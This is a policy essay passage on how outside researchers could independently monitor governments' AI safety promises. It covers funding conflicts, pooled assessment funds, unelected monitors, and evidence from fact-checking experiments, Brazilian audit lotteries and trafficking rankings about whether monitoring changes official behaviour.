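Every source of money for outside researchers creates a conflict of interest. AI companies have a stake in how researchers judge their models and the governments that might regulate them. A government that funds its own monitors can withdraw the money. A few charitable foundations pay for much of the field, which makes them a less safe source than they seem. One of the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. METR has relied on donations, and has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers.

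Direct payment from the companies being assessed is the clearest danger to independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The paper also warns about assessors who own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one.

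People often move between these organisations. Wang led a team at the UK institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an evaluation group, before he joined OpenAI. Such moves bring skills to both sides, and a ban would leave the institutes short of staff. The moves don't always make people lenient towards the company, since OpenAI fired both Wang and Balesni in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders. Requiring assessors to wait six months or a year before joining a company they have just assessed would deal with the worst cases.

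Politicians can also apply pressure directly. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false claims about elections, lost most of its staff in 2024 after congressional subpoenas and lawsuits. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure and pointed to expiring grants. Both may have contributed, and a group with short-term grants is easier to pressure. Even rich critics may be vulnerable. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models, and some commentators saw the label as retaliation.

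### Pooled funds and a "third way"

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund so that companies would not choose or pay their own assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million for a company that spent $19 billion and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, and assessors would rotate between companies.

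The main weakness of the White House Accord's audits is that a company can drop an assessor who displeases it. Pooled funding would prevent that. But contributions should not be based on capital spending, which is far lower for developers that rent their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, than for the cloud companies they rent from. Total spending on computing would be a fairer base. The fund would also be voluntary, so companies could all quit at once after a bad year, and assessors would still need their permission to see the models. A legal levy and a legal right of access would solve both problems.

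The fund would not pay for checking governments, and probably shouldn't, because AI companies gain when the public distrusts regulators. Several foundations and universities could pay for that work instead, each contributing a minority share that is fixed for some years in advance.

In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board makes a broader proposal for a "third way" between companies and states, made up of oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and councils of users. The model is the Oversight Board, whose rulings on Meta's decisions about individual posts bind the company. Its wider recommendations aren't binding, but a committee tracks and publishes what Meta does about each one. The essay admits that Meta chose many of the board's first members and is still its only funder.

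The public tracking would transfer well to AI policy, but the binding rulings would not. They work because Meta agreed to them and because a single post is a small matter, which the company can put right the next day. A ruling against the release of a frontier model could cost billions. Nor should an elected government let a private board overrule it. The essay also proposes that the new layer be "answerable only to the public interest". By Bovens's definition that is not accountability, because there is nobody in particular who can question the boards and watchdogs. They would need to answer to a forum, such as a parliamentary committee that reviewed their work every few years.

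### The case against unelected monitors

Ministers can fairly object that nobody elected the researchers and that many have policy aims. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and Koivula was a fellow there when he proposed the pooled fund. Tlaie was at SaferAI, which works on measuring AI risks and might seek money from the fund.

The objection has little force on plain questions of fact, such as whether the National Cyber Action Plan came out on 9 December, because the answer doesn't depend on who checks. It has more force on the choice of which promises to check and where to set the threshold for success, which made a large difference to the American AI Action Plan's score. A monitor who wants regulation can ignore the promises a government kept, and one who opposes it can count press releases as progress.

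Published methods are the best protection. A monitor should set the list and the tests in advance and, like Wang and colleagues, publish every row so that readers can find mistakes.

Monitors should declare their funders, shares and recent employers, as well as any laws they have campaigned for, which people tend to leave out. Readers can use these declarations to decide which judgements to examine closely, though declaring an interest doesn't remove the bias.

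Governments should also have a right of reply. Two weeks is enough for a department to point out a document the researcher missed, and the monitor can print the response in full next to the finding. The department should not get a veto or an open-ended extension, or it will use the reply to delay publication.

A final safeguard would be to have two groups, with different funders and opposite views on regulation, score the same ten promises without seeing each other's work. This would double the cost, but the added expense should be small for only ten promises. If the groups agreed on a score, ministers would find it harder to blame the researchers' politics. Any disagreements would show legislators which evidence to ask for.

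## Whether monitoring changes what governments do

Monitoring can reveal that a government has broken a promise on AI, prompt officials to act on the failure, and lead voters and legislators to punish them. People often confuse these three effects, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Even if two groups of researchers with opposite politics agree that a government has broken its promise, officials may do nothing about it and may face no punishment.

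Monitors can reveal failures. Stanford's researchers, for example, could not confirm all the tasks that the White House said agencies had completed under Biden's AI order. It is much harder to show that officials behave differently as a result, because that requires knowing what they would have done without monitoring. The best evidence comes from outside AI, mostly from cases where monitoring was assigned at random.

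### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether the threat of exposure makes politicians more careful. They studied 1,169 state legislators in nine US states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner. Before the November 2012 election, they sent three letters to a randomly chosen third of the legislators, warning that a bad rating could damage their reputations and cost them votes. Another third got letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the rest got nothing.

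By election day, PolitiFact or the press had questioned the accuracy of statements by 1.3% of the legislators on the warning list and 2.8% of the others. The warnings therefore seem to have cut criticism by about half, and the researchers found no sign that the warned legislators spoke less. But only 27 legislators were criticized, five on the warning list and 22 in the other two groups. If the letters had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time under the researchers' one-sided test. Under the more usual two-sided test, it would occur almost 6% of the time, just above the conventional cut-off of 5%.

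*Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma, 2023) describes a later experiment in which legislators received a similar warning around the time of Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. It found only "limited evidence" that the warning made their Twitter posts more accurate.

Actual fact-checks may work better than warnings. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, worked with the Italian fact-checker Pagella Politica in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, they identified which of 55 MPs had made a false statement the week before and picked one of them at random. Pagella Politica then published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. Afterwards these ten politicians made fewer false statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the weekly number normally varies). The effect lasted up to eight weeks. Ten is a small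 sample, but the researchers found a similar effect in a pilot and in a separate study without random selection.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each to examine the accounts and check whether the schools and medicines it had paid for existed. It published the findings and sent them to prosecutors. Because the lottery was random, researchers can compare audited municipalities with similar ones not yet audited.

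*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. The program had covered 1,949 municipalities by then, so this is much firmer evidence than a sample of 27 legislators. The audits also seem to have deterred mayors who only heard about them. In places with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%.

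Mayors seem to have feared the courts more than the voters. An audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that the risk of legal penalties explains 72% of the fall in corruption. That estimate depends on their model of how mayors make decisions, whereas the 8% fall itself comes directly from the lottery. The researchers found no reduction in mismanagement, meaning irregularities that did not involve corruption. Mayors may find it easier to stop stealing than to make a badly run office competent, or mismanagement may have carried a smaller penalty.

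Their review of other research also covers audits in Indonesia and Puerto Rico. In Indonesia, 24% of the reported spending on a village infrastructure project was missing, and telling villages that an audit was certain cut this by eight percentage points. In Puerto Rico, audits published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later rounds. Brazilian mayors, unlike Puerto Rican ones, could not predict when they would be audited. An audit office could apply the Brazilian approach to AI by picking a few government commitments at random each year and examining them in depth. Departments would then have a reason to keep all their commitments.

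### Whether voters punish failure

The same lottery provides the best-known evidence that voters respond to monitoring. Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004, comparing those audited before the election with those audited after it. On average, the early audits made no significant difference to whether mayors won. But an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points where auditors had found two corrupt violations, and by almost 14 points where they had found three.

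Local radio made the effect larger in both directions. A mayor's chance of re-election fell by 11 points where there was one station and auditors found two violations, and rose by 17 points where there was local radio and auditors found no corruption. Monitors of AI policy should therefore publicise the promises governments keep as well as those they break, since politicians have less reason to keep a promise if they expect no credit for it.

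Most later experiments have found that voters don't respond. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations. The research teams agreed on their methods in advance and promised to publish whatever they found. Shortly before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters facts about how the politicians in office had performed. When the news was worse than voters had expected, support for the politician rose by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 3.5. Good news made no significant difference either.

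Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, pooled experiments on corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost nothing in real elections but about 32 points in surveys about hypothetical ones. The Brazilian trial in Dunning's project found the same contrast within one group of voters. Voters in the state of Pernambuco received fliers saying whether auditors had approved their mayor's accounts, and the fliers did not change how people said they had voted (Boas, Hidalgo and Melo 2019, *Norms versus Action*). But when these voters were asked about an imaginary mayor, he lost 44 points if his accounts had been rejected (Kuipers, *The Effect of Informing Voters About Incumbent Malfeasance in Brazil*). A poll in which most people say they would punish a party for breaking its AI promises is therefore very weak evidence that they would.

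Differences between the studies may explain why these results don't match the audit study's. The trials gave information to individuals in private, whereas mayors' opponents could use the Brazilian audits in their campaigns. In Viçosa, a challenger showed the report on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. The studies also measured different outcomes. Ferraz and Finan measured the chance of winning, which a small shift in votes can change a lot in a close race. Voters' existing beliefs matter too. In Mexico, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2019) found that voters rarely punished misconduct they had already expected. Most people already doubt that politicians try to keep their promises, so another broken promise may not surprise them.

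Evidence on punishment by legislators is weaker, because the figures on how often British governments accept committees' recommendations don't show what ministers would have done anyway.

### Rankings of countries

Monitors can also put pressure on a whole government by comparing it with others. Since 2001, the US State Department has published an annual report on human trafficking that sorts countries into tiers by how hard their governments are trying to stop it. The political scientists Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011 to examine whether countries responded by making trafficking a crime.

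Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in any given year as countries outside it. The lowest-ranked countries were the most likely to act. Falling to the "watch list" or below for the first time roughly doubled a country's chance of passing a law in the third year afterwards. The threat of losing American aid does not seem to explain this, since the US rarely imposed that penalty and the report affected even countries that got no aid.

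The State Department added countries that had a serious trafficking problem and enough information to assess it, and such countries might have acted anyway. A UN treaty adopted in 2000 was also pushing governments towards the same laws. Kelley and Simmons accounted for the treaty and many other differences, and the result held when they left out EU countries. They still acknowledge that their statistics cannot establish what caused the laws. They also measured whether governments passed laws, which does not show whether those governments caught any traffickers.

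### Did Stanford's tracker change anything?

The main claim that a tracker has changed AI policy comes from its creator, Stanford HAI, which published its first tracker of American AI requirements in December 2022. Stanford HAI credits the tracker with increasing transparency and public accountability, and says "we subsequently observed more agencies fulfilling requirements". After the findings came out, eight agencies posted an inventory of their AI uses or an explanation.

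The tracker may well have helped. An agency can publish an existing list in an afternoon, and embarrassment might be enough to make it do so. But several other things happened at about the same time:

- **A new statute.** Congress wrote the duty to publish inventories into law that same month.
- **New guidance.** Biden's order of October 2023 and the budget office's memo of 2024 set new tasks and deadlines. The memo also required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, so somebody now had the job of complying.
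- **Passing time.** Some late agencies would have filed eventually. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which made AI a more urgent subject for every government office.

The larger improvement in 2024, when most large agencies published compliance plans, is even weaker evidence that the tracker had an effect. The earlier count covered different duties and agencies, and Stanford HAI itself credits senior leadership for the improvement. Britain's register of algorithms also grew after *The Guardian* reported how few entries it had, but departments may already have been preparing the new ones.

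Another difficulty is that researchers tend to notice a problem when it is at its worst, and things often improve from there without help. In the Italian experiment, MPs who had made a false statement but whom the lottery did not select also made fewer false statements afterwards. Their improvement was a little under half that of the MPs who got a fact-check. A simple before-and-after comparison of the fact-checked MPs would therefore have overstated the effect of fact-checking.

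To isolate a tracker's effect, researchers would need to compare the agencies or duties it covered with similar ones it left out. Stanford's tracker covered every requirement in the documents it followed, so there was no comparison group. A better test would copy the design of the study that sent letters to American legislators. Researchers could list every overdue AI filing, choose half at random, and warn the agencies responsible for that half that they would soon be named publicly. Six months later, they would count how many filings in each half had appeared, and only then publish the names. New laws, new guidance and the passage of time would affect both halves equally.

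Such a test would need about 90 filings in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 30% of the unwarned filings and 50% of the warned ones appeared within six months. There are only 24 major agencies, so the test would have to include smaller ones or several duties per agency. Filings from the same agency tend to have the same outcome, which would raise the number needed. Agencies might also tell each other about the warnings, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The test is still feasible, and it would cost little more than the tracker.

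### How monitoring can backfire

Monitoring can also make governments behave worse, and researchers have measured some of the ways better than others.

| What may go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Politicians make vaguer promises | Italian MPs made a larger share of uncheckable statements after a fact-check, but the study did not examine promises |
| They make fewer promises | Italian MPs made fewer statements of all kinds, while the warned American legislators did not |
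| Officials choose easy outputs over hard outcomes | Researchers have seen this pattern in AI policy but have not shown that monitoring caused it |
| Disclosure satisfies critics and policy stays the same | Examples only |

The Italian result on vagueness is the most worrying. Mattozzi and colleagues found that politicians either said nothing or made claims that nobody could check, rather than replacing their false statements with true ones. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the warned legislators may have done the same, since the study's measures could not detect a shift to vaguer claims.

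A government could respond to a promise tracker in the same way. Burnham's office gave an exact date for the National Cyber Action Plan and none for the AI bill. If the press reports only missed deadlines, ministers will learn to avoid setting any. Monitors can reduce this risk by marking down vague promises, such as those with no date, on the day they are announced. They could also check whether a government's promises are getting vaguer by recording each year what share include a date and a named body.

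Governments often produce easy outputs in AI policy. The US Department of Energy's plan, for example, has "None" under every heading. But officials preferred easy tasks long before anyone tracked their work, so blaming monitoring would require evidence that it led them to move staff or money away from harder work.

The fear that disclosure will satisfy critics too easily is the hardest to test, because that requires knowing what they would have demanded without it. For example, a legislator who saw that American agencies had filed their compliance plans in 2024 might not have asked why so few of the plans explained how the safeguards worked. There is some evidence against at least one other fear, that officials merely learn to hide misconduct better. Avis and colleagues looked for signs that Brazilian mayors had done this with corruption and found none.

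### How far this carries over to AI safety

The fact-checking studies apply best to governments' statements about their own record. When the White House announces that agencies have finished every task, a tracker can check the claim much as PolitiFact would, and officials can easily avoid a bad rating by describing their progress more accurately. Keeping a promise is much harder. A minister who wants to pass an AI law needs time in Parliament and has to risk a dispute with companies and the US government. Evidence that fact-checking makes officials more careful about what they say is therefore only weak evidence that monitoring would produce a law.

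The Brazilian audits are closer to AI safety in one respect, because they examined what officials did with public money and power. But the auditors could open the accounts and visit the building sites. The National Audit Office and GAO come closest to having that access, if agencies cooperate with them, while academics have to rely on websites. Prosecutors could also use what the Brazilian auditors found. Most promises about AI safety have no legal force, so the threat of legal action, which seems to have mattered most in Brazil, is usually missing. That threat does exist under the EU's AI Act and for a few duties that Congress has written into law, and monitoring is more likely to change behaviour in those cases than on summit declarations.

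The effect of monitoring is also harder to measure when the harm is rare. Auditors in Brazil found corruption often enough that an 8% change could be measured. But a country may go years without an AI disaster despite careless oversight, or have one despite good oversight, so researchers can't judge a monitor by counting disasters. They can measure whether officials do more of what they promised, such as testing models before release, but the monitoring studies can't show whether those actions make people safer.

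Voters are probably the weakest source of pressure on governments. In *Competence versus Priorities*, Boas, Hidalgo and Toral found that Brazilian mayors lost support overall when voters learned that local schools were good. Only parents with children in those schools rewarded the mayor. Few voters have as direct a stake in whether an institute tests a frontier model, at least until something goes wrong. Monitors would do better to aim their findings at people who already have a reason to care and some power to act, such as committee members, opposition spokesmen, and officials named beside a missed deadline.

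A ranking of governments on AI safety might work, though probably less well than the trafficking report, because a university doesn't have the State Department's embassies or the weight of American foreign policy behind it. The US government is also unlikely to support a ranking that rewards AI regulation while Trump is president. The trafficking report's design is still worth copying, because countries reacted most strongly when they fell below a visible threshold. The G7 scores from Toronto have no such threshold, and a government with 88% has little to be ashamed of. Ministers would find it harder to ignore a short list of countries that have promised a law on frontier AI and have not introduced one. In December 2026, Britain would be on that list.
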